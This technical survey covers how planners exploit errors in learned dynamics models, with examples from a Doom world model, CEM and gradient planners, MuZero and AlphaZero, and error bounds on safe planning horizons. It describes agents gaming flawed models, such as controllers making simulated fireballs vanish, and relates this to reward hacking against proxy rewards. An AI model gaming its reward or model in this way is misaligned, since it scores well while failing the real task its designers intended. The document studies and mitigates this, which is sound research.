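Like a value function, a dynamics model trained on recorded experience can be badly wrong about actions missing from the data. Model exploitation occurs when a planner finds plans that score well because the model is wrong about them.

Exploiting model errors differs from compounding error, which affects every plan. Suppose a robot has to push a cube to a goal, and its model predicts that each push moves the cube 10.2 centimetres when the true distance is 10. After five pushes, the predicted position is a centimetre off, even if the robot chose the pushes at random. Now suppose the model is exact for ordinary pushes but predicts that one odd combination of movements sends the cube straight to the goal, when in reality the arm would miss the cube. If one plan in 1,000 contains this combination, a single random plan will rarely include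 it, but a planner that compares 300 random plans has a 26 per cent chance of considering at least one that does, and will choose it if no other plan scores as well. With 9,000 random plans, the chance of considering one is over 99.9 per cent.

The two problems often occur together. Small errors early in a simulated plan can lead to unfamiliar states, where the model makes larger errors that the planner can exploit.

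*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π in the real environment and Ĵ(π) its expected return in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies for which

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

The definition concerns how the model ranks policies, so a model that overestimates every policy by the same amount is not exploitable. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. It credits the term to Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) and Janner and colleagues (2019), though it cites research from 1995 for the underlying problem of behaviour that works in simulation but fails in reality.

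### How the planner reaches the errors

Exploitation usually starts with limited data. Recordings of an expert stacking blocks, for example, contain few clumsy grasps. Training penalizes the model only for wrong predictions about recorded transitions, so its predictions elsewhere depend on how the network generalizes. Some of these predictions are too favourable and others too unfavourable.

The planner searches for plans with high predicted scores, so it selects those that rely on model errors inflating the score. When the robot carries out such a plan, it does not reach the predicted final state, so it never collects the reward.

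### An agent trained inside a simulation of Doom

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) gave an early demonstration with a task from the video game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the agent, whose score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. An average of 750 over 100 episodes counts as solving the task.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in a game. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict a probability distribution over the next frame's numbers, and whether the agent would die. Together the two networks could replace the game, and the researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to train a small controller entirely inside this simulation. The algorithm optimized before the agent played, whereas a planner optimizes at each decision, but both select for high scores in the model.

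In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all in some episodes. When a fireball did start to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller also received the second network's internal state as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber thought made exploits easier to find.

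They then varied the temperature, which controls how much randomness the simulation uses when it draws the next state from the predicted distribution. The table gives the average scores of controllers trained at five temperatures.

| Temperature | Score in the simulation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
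| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controller with the highest imagined score scored lowest of the five in the real game. Random play scores 210 in the real game, and the best entry on the public leaderboard at the time scored 820.

Noise helped partly by making the simulation more complete. The model's predicted distribution combines distinct possibilities, such as a monster firing or not firing. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulation never switched to the possibility in which fireballs form, so the monsters never shot, regardless of what the agent did. Almost any controller would have scored well in that simulation and none could have learned to dodge, so this is not exploitation in the strict sense.

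Noise also made exploits harder to find, since a trick that depends on an exact sequence of simulated states fails when those states vary. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulation was harder than the real game, and the controller survived longer in the real game than in training. At 1.30, the simulation was so hard that the controller learned less from it. Finding the best temperature required scores from the real game, because the temperatures with the highest imagined scores did poorly there.

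### Searches that lose a good plan

A planner that searches before each decision can find a good plan and then replace it with one that exploits errors in the model. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured how often this happens with several published world models. These models predict the features that an image-recognition network would extract from future camera frames. The planner scores each plan by the distance between the features predicted for its final state and those of a goal image, and smaller distances are better.

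Tian and colleagues mainly used the cross-entropy method (CEM) for planning. It samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples 300 more around those, and repeats this for 30 iterations. They executed the current plan in a simulator after every iteration.

In the Wall task, an agent has to go through a door between two rooms. With the DINO-WM world model, the success rate peaked at 56 per cent after 11 iterations, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout the first 30 iterations. For 122 of the 148 problems, the search found a plan that worked, but the final plan failed on 64 of those 122. Wherever the researchers could compare the two plans, the failing one had the lower predicted cost.

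To find out why, they executed 50 candidate plans from the same iteration. At iteration 10, when two candidates differed in predicted cost, on average 85 per cent of that difference was also present in their true costs. At iteration 20, only 44 per cent was, and the rest was model error. Selection bias had grown during the search, probably because the remaining candidates differed less in true quality.

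In this case the exploited error came from faulty data. The agent's stored positions showed only half the movement visible in the camera frames, so the model underestimated how far an action would move the agent. The failing plans used actions that were too large. The model's validation loss had looked normal. After fine-tuning on corrected positions, the planner lost 5 per cent of the problems it had solved, compared with 52 per cent before.

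Limiting actions to the range in the training data reduced this loss only to 37 per cent. In Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, the same limit left the planner's loss unchanged at 16 per cent. Only 3 per cent of its actions had been outside the range. The failing plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

The predicted outcomes did not help identify these plans either. In Wall, all but one of the failing plans had a predicted final state as close to the training data as a real frame would be. This is unsurprising, since the planner had selected plans whose predicted final states resembled a real picture of the goal.

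### Sampling, gradients and tree search

Tian and colleagues also tested model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which samples action sequences and averages them, giving much more weight to those with low predicted costs. The table gives the percentage of its solved problems that each planner then lost.

| World model and task | CEM | MPPI |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | 52 | 68 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | 14 | 32 |
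| LeWM, Cube | 16 | 17 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | 7 | 7 |

MPPI did worse on Wall, but changing the world model made a larger difference than changing the planner. Of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner tested, seven lost 14 to 68 per cent of solved problems, and six lost at most 8 per cent.

A gradient-based planner calculates how a small change in each action would affect the predicted cost, then adjusts all the actions to lower it. It can therefore exploit a slight model error that a few hundred random samples might miss. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, compared this method with CEM on a maze task, using the DINO-WM world model. The longer the gradient-based planner ran, the more the actual final distance from the goal exceeded the distance the model predicted. With CEM, the two distances were nearly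 equal.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest that gradient steps lead the planner smoothly into states outside the training data. They add that training a model to predict the next state does not make its gradients reliable, so the planner can also get stuck in poor solutions.

CEM's good result depended on the task. Tian and colleagues likewise found that CEM lost none of its solved problems in a maze with DINO-WM, but it lost half of its solved problems on Wall. This may be because the errors affected different numbers of plans. CEM moves towards a group of 30 good samples, so it may not be drawn to an error that affects only a tiny set of plans, whereas the halved movement on Wall affected plans everywhere. Neither study tested this explanation.

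Tree search usually chooses from a list of actions, so it cannot fine-tune an action to exploit a model error as a gradient-based planner can. It can still combine actions in ways the data never covered. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, warns that MCTS may repeatedly choose branches where the model is too optimistic. *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) describes how this can happen with a fixed dataset when the search leaves the region the data cover and errors then compound along its path.

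A policy prior can keep the search closer to familiar actions. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) studied MuZero, a DeepMind program that runs MCTS in a learned model, and found that the model became less accurate for policies unlike those that collected its data. In two simple control tasks, planning with enough simulations improved on the policy prior alone, but model error limited the improvement.

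*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) argues that MuZero's value estimates get worse as it simulates further ahead, but that averaging more of them can offset this. Averaging helps only if the errors partly cancel, so it would not remove an optimistic error shared by a whole branch. These MuZero studies did not test CEM or a gradient-based planner on the same model, so they do not show which kind of planner exploits errors most.

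### Small gaps in Dream-MPC

A gradient-based planner can also keep its plans realistic. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) starts from five action sequences proposed by a policy network and improves each with a single gradient step. The agent executes the first action of the best sequence and then plans again.

Spieler and Behnke checked whether their planner exploited errors in the learned model on Acrobot Swingup, a task in which the agent swings up a two-link pendulum. The planner looked 15 steps ahead. Over three training runs, with ten test episodes each, the average difference between predicted and actual returns was quite small. They think that the prediction horizon was short enough to keep errors small and that replanning at every step helped compensate for them. This version of the planner had no penalty for uncertainty, so such a penalty cannot explain the result. They suggest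 elsewhere that gradient-based plans stay near the policy network's own actions, which makes the model less likely to receive unfamiliar inputs.

This evidence comes from one task, and Spieler and Behnke acknowledge that models of other environments may be less accurate. The planner also searched very little, evaluating the world model 75 times per decision, compared with 120,000 for an earlier gradient-based planner. In some other environments, more gradient steps or a longer horizon lowered performance. They say an inaccurate model may be the cause.

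Replanning does not always make up for a bad search. Tian and colleagues found that replanning raised CEM's success rate on the Cube task only from 64 to 70 per cent.

### Retraining on the planner's failures

A planner that runs few simulations per decision can still exploit a model's errors if it learned to do so during training. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) introduced RP1, a neural network planner that repeatedly improves a draft plan. RP1 simulates nine plans per decision, compared with 9,000 for CEM. But Sommer and Schilling trained it on simulated outcomes, using gradients passed through a fixed world model, so training could reward plans that exploit the model's errors.

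In the failures inspected in the Cube task, where the arm has to pick up a cube and place it at a goal, the world model LeWM predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed. A better search could not have corrected this, because the missed grasps looked successful in the model.

Sommer and Schilling therefore retrained the model in rounds. In each round, they collected 3,600 episodes by running the planner in the real environment (itself a simulator), fine-tuned the world model on an equal mix of these episodes and the original data, and then retrained the planner. The table shows the results for LeWM and a second world model, PLDM. Doing nothing succeeds in 56 per cent of these problems, so the adjusted score counts that rate as 0 and perfect success as 100.

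| World model | Rounds of retraining | Success rate, before and after | Adjusted score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 1 | 92.7 → 95.0 | 83.4 → 88.6 |
| PLDM | 2 | 85.3 → 93.3 | 66.6 → 84.8 |

Sommer and Schilling report that the false grasps became much less common in LeWM, but give no count. The gain was larger with PLDM, for which they had not reported false grasps, so part of the benefit may have come from a generally better model. On validation problems, a second round raised the success rate with PLDM from 83 to 90 per cent but brought no improvement with LeWM.

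Retraining a dynamics model on a planner's own plans does not always raise the planner's success rate. Agrawal and colleagues tried this with their gradient-based planner, using a simulator to find where each plan actually led. Success rose from 68 to 88 per cent in a maze, but stayed at 80 per cent in the Wall task and 76 per cent in a block-pushing task.

Adversarial training worked better. It makes small changes to recorded states and actions in the direction that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the altered examples. This raised success to 98 per cent in the maze, 96 per cent on Wall and 92 per cent in the pushing task. The predicted cost also changed more smoothly with the planned actions, which suggests unreliable gradients had caused much of the problem.

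### Repair without new experience

Collecting failures can be expensive or dangerous, as with a self-driving car. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes asking people to compare pairs of imagined trajectories and choose the more physically realistic one. In its example, one imagined route through a maze takes seven steps and another takes three by passing through a wall. People must judge realism rather than success, because someone judging success might prefer the shorter route and so reinforce the exploit.

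The method gives each trajectory a score ℓ, the sum of the log-probabilities that the model assigns to its transitions. It treats the probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B as

1 / (1 + e^−(ℓ(A) − ℓ(B)))

If the realistic route has ℓ = −3 and the route through the wall has ℓ = −2, the correct answer has a probability of 27 per cent. Training on the person's answer makes the realistic transitions more probable and the step through the wall less probable. RENEW draws more of its comparisons from states where the predictions of an ensemble of models differ, because exploitable errors are more likely there.

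With 1,600 comparisons, RENEW raised the share of correctly predicted transitions in 10-by-10 mazes from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent. Choosing the starting states uniformly at random raised it to 93.2 per cent. In 20-by-20 mazes, RENEW raised the share from 87.9 to 94.9 per cent.

However, a program that knew the true transitions provided the answers, whereas people would make mistakes. The maze experiment also measured the model's accuracy rather than a planner's success. A planner could still choose plans that rely on the few transitions the model gets wrong, so exploitation may not fall in proportion as accuracy rises.

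Tian and colleagues leave the world model unchanged and add a penalty to the planner's objective. Their world models predict one state for every five actions. A small additional network takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates the sum of the actions between them, and the planner penalizes plans whose actions do not match these estimates. On Wall, the model predicts only a small movement for an oversized action, so the estimate does not match the action. With the penalty, CEM's success rate rose from 39 to 76 per cent, compared with 82 per cent from fine-tuning the model on corrected positions.

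In Cube, the check raised success from 64 to 79 per cent. It might still miss a false grasp if the predicted movement of the arm matches the planned actions and only the cube's predicted movement is wrong. The check did not significantly help planners that had rarely lost a solved problem. With JEPA-WM in the block-pushing task, success fell from 67 to 52 per cent.

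## How model error limits the safe planning horizon

Retraining a dynamics model reduces its errors but does not remove them, and the size of the remaining errors limits how far ahead a planner can safely look. The theorems about this limit use the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that still matter under a discount factor of γ. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

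### The simulation lemma

The basic result is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. It limits how much a policy's value in the model can differ from its value in the real environment. Assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the model's largest error in predicting a reward, and let δ be the largest share of probability that it assigns to the wrong next states. If a push really moves a cube to the goal 90 per cent of the time and the model predicts 92 per cent, the share for that push is 0.02. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a form of the lemma equivalent to

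value error ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γδ / (1 − γ)²

A reward error affects one step at a time, so the total error grows in proportion to the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). A transition error puts the simulation in the wrong state, so every later reward may be wrong too. This can happen at about 1/(1 − γ) steps, and each time it can affect up to 1/(1 − γ) of future reward, so the total error can grow with the square of the effective horizon.

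Zhu and colleagues show that errors can grow this fast. In their example, an agent collects a reward at every step after the first, but the model predicts a small chance at each step of entering a state with no further reward. With a reward of 1 and a chance of 1 per cent, the model underestimates the total by 0.44 over 10 steps and by 1.79 over 20, so doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the error.

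The growth has to slow down eventually, because a model cannot be wrong about more than the whole reward. Lobel and Parr point out that the original lemma ignores this. It lets the model misplace another δ of probability at every step, even after the total has passed 100 per cent. They instead track how much of the model's predicted distribution still overlaps with the real one, which is at least (1 − δ)^t after t steps. With exact rewards, this gives

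value error ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

No smaller bound is possible, because in some problems the error is exactly this large. In those problems, the model's error has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − δ). The table compares the two bounds for δ = 0.01.

| Discount factor γ | Highest possible value | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
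| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

At γ = 0.999, the original bound is useless because it is ten times the highest possible value. The tight bound still allows serious error, since a 1 per cent transition error can halve a policy's estimated value at γ = 0.99.

A planner's regret can be twice the value error, because the model may underestimate the value of the best policy and overestimate another's by the same amount. In a one-step example from Zhu and colleagues, two actions have true rewards of 2 and 0, and the model predicts 1 for both. Each prediction is off by 1, but a planner that breaks the tie by choosing the worse action loses 2.

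### Four sources of planning error

A tree search also makes errors at its leaves and by running too few simulations. Wang, Wang and Pajarinen (2026), in *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning*, prove a bound that combines these with the model's errors, for a MuZero-style search over subgoals. With high probability, the regret of the chosen subgoal is at most twice the sum of three terms:

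leaf values: γ^H ε_V

rewards and transitions: (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ) × (ε_R + γLd)

search: a term proportional to V_max / √N_min

Here H is the search depth, ε_V is the value function's largest error, and d is an upper bound on the average distance between the predicted and real next states. L measures how steeply the true value changes with that distance. V_max is the largest return possible within H steps, and N_min is the number of visits to the least-visited option at the root.

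Running more simulations reduces only the search term. Searching deeper reduces the leaf term but increases the model term, as in the bound of Sikchi and colleagues. Suppose γ = 0.95 and ε_V = 1, and let m = ε_R + γLd be the model's error per step. The leaf and model terms then add up as follows.

| Search depth | m = 0.02 | m = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 1.40 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 1.92 |

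Deeper search lowers this sum only if ε_V is larger than m times the effective horizon, which here requires m to be below 0.05. Under the formula, the best depth is therefore either the maximum or the minimum, but in practice it is often in between. *HaM-World* (2026) reports that, with a fixed learned model, the best planning depth on each of four control tasks was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, returns on three of the tasks were 9 to 86 per cent lower than at the usual setting of 6.

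The difference can arise because the theorem applies the same limit on model error to every state the search reaches, while a real model's predictions tend to get worse as a simulated plan gets longer. Search error can also contribute because it grows with V_max, which increases with depth, so a deeper search needs more simulations to be equally reliable.

### Planning less far ahead when data are scarce

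A planner with little data can choose better policies by planning as if the distant future mattered less than it does. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* by separating two discount factors. The evaluation factor belongs to the task and is used to calculate a policy's true value. The planner uses the guidance factor inside its model, and this factor can be smaller.

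The researchers generated 1,000 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. In each state, each action could lead to five randomly chosen states, with random probabilities. The evaluation discount factor was always 0.99. For each problem, they simulated 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes: 5, 10, 20 and 50 episodes of ten random actions. They estimated a model from each dataset by counting transitions and averaging rewards. They computed the model's optimal policy for guidance discount factors from 0 to 0.99 and measured how much value each policy lost in the true problem.

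As the guidance factor rose, the loss fell and then rose again. The best guidance factor averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 and increased with the amount of data. Even at 0.65, the effective horizon is less than three steps, compared with 100 for the task. The planner solved every model exactly, so a more thorough search would not have reduced the loss.

Random problems of this kind probably favour short horizons, because random transitions quickly wipe out the effect of each action. In a maze with one distant reward, a planner with a three-step horizon would give the goal almost no weight. The exact numbers are therefore unlikely to carry over to other tasks, but the finding that the best horizon grows with more data is more general. *POMRL* (2022) reports the same pattern and finds that better prior knowledge of the transitions also lengthens the best horizon.

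Jiang and colleagues explain the result as overfitting. In ordinary machine learning, a model that is too flexible for its data fits the noise, so its error keeps falling on the training data but rises on new data. A planner can overfit in a similar way when it picks the policy with the highest value in an estimated model. Raising the guidance factor makes the planner more flexible, because more policies could turn out to be optimal. At a factor of 0, only the policy that always takes the highest immediate reward can be optimal (assuming no ties). As the factor approaches 1, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be optimal in a problem with ten states and two actions. Selection bias tends to grow with the number of candidate policies.

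Their bound on the loss has a term for each side of the trade-off. For rewards between 0 and 1, it is

loss ≤ [ 1/(1 − γ_eval) − 1/(1 − γ) ] + 2/(1 − γ)² × √( ln(2SAΠ/p) / 2n )

γ_eval is the evaluation factor and γ is the guidance factor. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, Π is the number of policies that could be optimal, n is the number of samples of each action in each state, and p is the probability that the bound fails. The first term is the loss from ignoring the distant future. The second is the loss from relying on the model, and it contains the squared effective horizon from the simulation lemma.

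The bound has the same general shape as the results but is much larger than the measured losses. With γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.6, the first term alone is 97.5 out of a possible 100, while the losses in the example problem that Jiang and colleagues plot were about 5 at most. In practice, they could choose a good guidance factor by cross-validation, testing each policy in a model built from data held back from planning.

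A shorter horizon can also help when the simulator is exact but the search runs too few simulations. Jiang and colleagues ran UCT with an exact simulator on RockSample, a task in which a rover looks for valuable rocks. An intermediate search depth earned the most reward at 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 simulations per decision, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

### Why almost every imperfect model is exploitable

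These bounds all concern the size of errors, but a planner prefers a worse policy to a better one only when the model reverses their ranking. A model that does this for any pair of policies is called exploitable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that nearly every imperfect model is exploitable when the planner can adjust its action probabilities continuously. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly and cases where all policies have equal value, either in reality or in the model.

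In a small example, a robot starts in room A or room B with equal probability and has one chance to press a button that may open the exit. The button works 80 per cent of the time in A and 40 per cent in B, but the model swaps these figures. If the robot presses with probability p in A and q in B, its true chance of getting out is 0.4p + 0.2q, but the model predicts 0.2p + 0.4q.

| Policy | True chance | Chance in the model |
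|---|---|---|
| p = 0.7, q = 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| p = 0.6, q = 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

The first policy has a higher return than the second in reality but a lower one in the model. The general proof uses the gradient of a policy's return, which is the direction in which a small change to the policy's action probabilities raises the return fastest. If the true gradient and the model's gradient point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other. In the example, raising p and lowering q by the same amount does this.

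The remaining case is a model whose gradient points the same way as the true gradient throughout some region of policies. The paper proves that such a model must rank all policies correctly. This is because a policy's return is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, and the behaviour of such a function in a small region determines it everywhere.

The theorem still holds if the planner considers only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones, because small changes are possible within both sets. But a reversed ranking can be harmless. In the example, always pressing the button is the best policy both in reality and in the model, so a planner that optimizes fully makes the right choice. Among policies close to that one, those ranked in the wrong order differ little in how often they succeed. Pressing 90 per cent of the time in B and always in A succeeds 58 per cent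 of the time, while pressing 90 per cent of the time in A and always in B succeeds 56 per cent of the time.

### The link to reward hacking

The definition of an exploitable model adapts one that Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave for reward functions in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a true reward and a proxy hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Suppose a household robot should clean the attic, bedroom and kitchen, each equally important, but its proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. Cleaning only the attic then earns more proxy reward than cleaning only the other two rooms, but less true reward.

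Skalse and colleagues had already proved that hackable pairs of reward functions are just as hard to avoid. Their proof relies on a policy's return being linear in the rewards. It doesn't carry over to dynamics models because the return isn't linear in the transition probabilities, which multiply along a path. The gradient proof covers both reward functions and dynamics models.

Whenever a wrong dynamics model reverses the ranking of two policies, a wrong reward could cause the same reversal. Suppose policy π is better in reality but the model ranks π′ higher. We can keep the true dynamics and set the reward for each action in each state to the discounted number of times π′ takes it minus the discounted number of times π does. Under this reward, π′ beats π by the sum of the squared differences, which is always positive. This reward reproduces the reversal for that one pair, but not the model's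 whole ranking of policies.

The converse fails because some wrong rewards cause reversals that no dynamics model could. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each press of a green button, and the proxy reward is 1 for each press of a red one. The proxy reverses the ranking of "always green" and "always red". A wrong dynamics model can change only the robot's predicted location, which doesn't affect the reward in this task. With the true reward, "always green" therefore ranks first under every dynamics model.

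The two problems also differ when the planner chooses from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, there is then a proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward but never reverses the order of any two. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a task with three policies for which no such dynamics model exists. Every dynamics model ranks those three policies correctly, which makes the counterexample less worrying.

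### The safe horizon

Since reversals are nearly unavoidable, the paper also derives a limit on their size. It calls a model ε-exploitable if reality favours one policy by more than ε while the model favours the other by more than ε. For both to happen, the model's value error must exceed ε for at least one of the two policies. The tight simulation lemma rules this out, for rewards between 0 and 1, as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

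H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

For ε = 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ.

| Model error δ | Safe effective horizon | Largest safe γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.909 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 0.990 |
| 0.000001 | 1,001 | 0.999 |

Making the model a hundred times more accurate, from δ = 0.01 to 0.0001, extends the safe horizon only about ninefold. The safe horizon grows roughly with the square root of the model's accuracy because the error bound in the simulation lemma grows with the square of the effective horizon. This relationship also depends on keeping ε fixed while the highest possible return grows with the horizon. If the designer instead tolerates reversals of up to 10 per cent of the highest possible return, the same improvement extends the safe horizon from 12 steps to 1,112.

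Even within the safe horizon, the planner's regret can reach 2ε, as in the tied example from Zhu and colleagues, because the planner chooses the worse policy if the model rates it even slightly higher. A planner can also stay within the limit by using a smaller γ than the task's, but the guarantee then covers rankings under the smaller γ, and ignoring the distant future has the drawback that Jiang and colleagues describe.

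The bound is tight, since the paper constructs a two-state problem that reaches it, but ordinary errors can cause much smaller reversals. The paper compares the bound with actual reversals in three-state problems with γ = 0.9, where the highest possible return is 10. One model had δ = 0.14, and the bound allowed reversals of up to 5.6, but the model ranked all the tested policies correctly. A second model had δ = 0.64 and a bound of 8.5, and its largest reversal was 4.35. A third had a larger error, δ = 0.81, but its largest reversal was only 0.66.

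The theorem also assumes a finite number of states, and its measure of error suits robots poorly. If a model predicts that a push moves a cube 10.2 centimetres when the true distance is always 10, it assigns no probability to the correct outcome. Then δ is 1, the largest possible error, and for ε = 1 the formula gives a safe horizon of two steps. A planner might still push the cube accurately for much longer, but the formula does not reflect this because δ does not measure how close a wrong prediction is.

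Average prediction error is relatively easy to measure, but it can be a misleading guide to how well a model plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three trained versions of the world model LeWM on the same navigation episodes in a two-room environment. The version with the largest one-step error was the best at planning over a long horizon. It succeeded in 23 episodes where the original developers' version failed, and failed in only 2 where that version succeeded. The more accurate versions may have done worse because they led the planner to choose extreme actions, but the versions also differed in how much past context they used, and three models are too few to separate the two possible causes.

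## What limits error in AlphaZero and MuZero

The best-known programs that search over learned values are very strong, and in board games they get stronger when they search longer. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. In 100 games against the chess engine Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, and its strength rose faster with thinking time than Stockfish's did.

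### The training loop

AlphaZero's neural network has two outputs: a policy prior P, which gives each move a probability, and a value v between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win. The network starts with random weights, and the program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 800 simulations of MCTS, then picks a move at random in proportion to the visits. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. For each position, training adjusts the network to reduce

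(z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln P(a)

plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing. Here π(a) is the share of visits that the search gave to move a. The first term pulls the value towards the result of the game, and the second pulls the prior towards the search's choices. Suppose the network values a position at +0.6 and gives one move a prior of 5 per cent. The search then gives that move 60 per cent of the visits, and the program loses the game. Training lowers the value towards −1 and raises the prior towards 60 per cent. The updated network guides the next games, and in chess AlphaZero played 44 million of them.

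This value target protects AlphaZero from the runaway overestimation seen in Q-learning, because z contains none of the network's own estimates. Self-play also tends to expose overrated positions. The search steers towards them, the program loses from them, and the losses lower their estimated value. But this correction depends on the opponent, which is the same program, and if neither side finds the refutation, the result of the game reinforces the error.

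The training loop also needs searches large enough to produce results that differ from the network's prior. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that small searches may mostly return the move the network already rated highest, which produces many training positions but little new information about which moves are good.

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compared AlphaZero with exact solutions of two games, including Chomp, in which players take turns biting a chocolate bar and whoever eats the poisoned corner loses. It argues that errors in the prior and the value distort the search, which then distorts the games and targets used in later training. Adding another training signal brought play much closer to the exact solution, especially in Chomp, so the standard training loop was probably not correcting enough errors by itself.

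### One selection step

The rule that AlphaZero uses to choose which move to simulate is called PUCT. In the simpler form given earlier, a constant c scales the exploration bonus. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the full version, with the constants they took over from AlphaZero for board games:

Q(a) + P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)) × [ 1.25 + ln( (N + 19,653) / 19,652 ) ]

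N is the number of visits to the current state, and n(a) is the number of those visits that went through move a. The bracketed term grows only from 1.25 to 1.29 over the first 800 simulations. Scores in this formula run from 0 to 1, and an unvisited move starts at 0.

Suppose a position has three legal moves and the search has run 100 simulations.

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average score | Bonus | Total |
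|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.55 | 0.106 | 0.656 |
| B | 0.34 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.138 | 0.638 |
| C | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0.753 | 0.753 |

The search tries C. Suppose the network scores the resulting position at 0.80, when C is really worth 0.25. C's total jumps to 1.18, so the next simulation also goes through C and reaches the opponent's best reply, which the network correctly scores at 0.25. C's average falls to 0.53 and its total to 0.78, which is still the highest. A third simulation also returns 0.25, which lowers C's average to 0.43 and its total to 0.62, and the search goes back to A. The search has wasted three simulations on C because of the wrong score, but a planner that chose the highest-scoring leaf would have played C.

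The search recovered because the network evaluated the positions after C accurately. If it had scored all of them at 0.80, the search would have kept visiting C and eventually played it.

As with CrazyAra's knight sacrifice, a low enough prior would have kept the search from trying C. With a prior of 0.01, C's total would still be only 0.36 after 800 simulations. During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root, so the search occasionally tries such moves.

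Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging in MCTS may help AlphaZero combine a neural network with search. They argue that the network's spurious errors tend to cancel when MCTS averages over a large subtree, whereas minimax carries the largest errors to the root. The match against Stockfish did not test this explanation, because the two programs also had different evaluators. They also overstate the weakness of minimax, which discards many extreme scores before they reach the root when maximizing and minimizing layers alternate.

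AlphaZero also limits error by using the rules of the game to compute every position in the tree, exclude illegal moves and score finished games. Its search can therefore assign the wrong value to a position, but the positions in the tree are always the ones the moves would produce.

### The prior as a penalty

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, show that the prior restrains the search in a precise sense. The shares of visits that PUCT gives to the moves approximate the probabilities y(a) that maximize

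Σ Q(a) y(a) − λ Σ P(a) ln( P(a) / y(a) )

The first sum is the average score of a player who picks moves with probabilities y. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when y equals the prior and grows as y moves away from it. The search therefore behaves as if it were maximizing the average score minus a penalty for leaving the prior. The weight of the penalty is λ = c√N / (A + N), where A is the number of available moves and c is the bracket in the PUCT formula, which Grill and colleagues treat as a constant. As the search gets longer, λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N.

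Suppose a familiar move has a prior of 0.9 and a correct score of 0.50. An unfamiliar move has a prior of 0.1 and a score of 0.60, but its true value is 0.40. With c = 1.25 and both scores held fixed, the solution is as follows.

| Simulations | Penalty weight λ | Unfamiliar move's share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.170 | 19% |
| 800 | 0.044 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 89% |

In matches, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, so it would choose the worse move once the search reaches about 400 simulations. The prior only delays the effect of a wrong score. In a real search the scores can change, because more simulations also examine more positions below the unfamiliar move and may reveal that it is bad. More search helps if it corrects the score before the penalty becomes too weak to matter.

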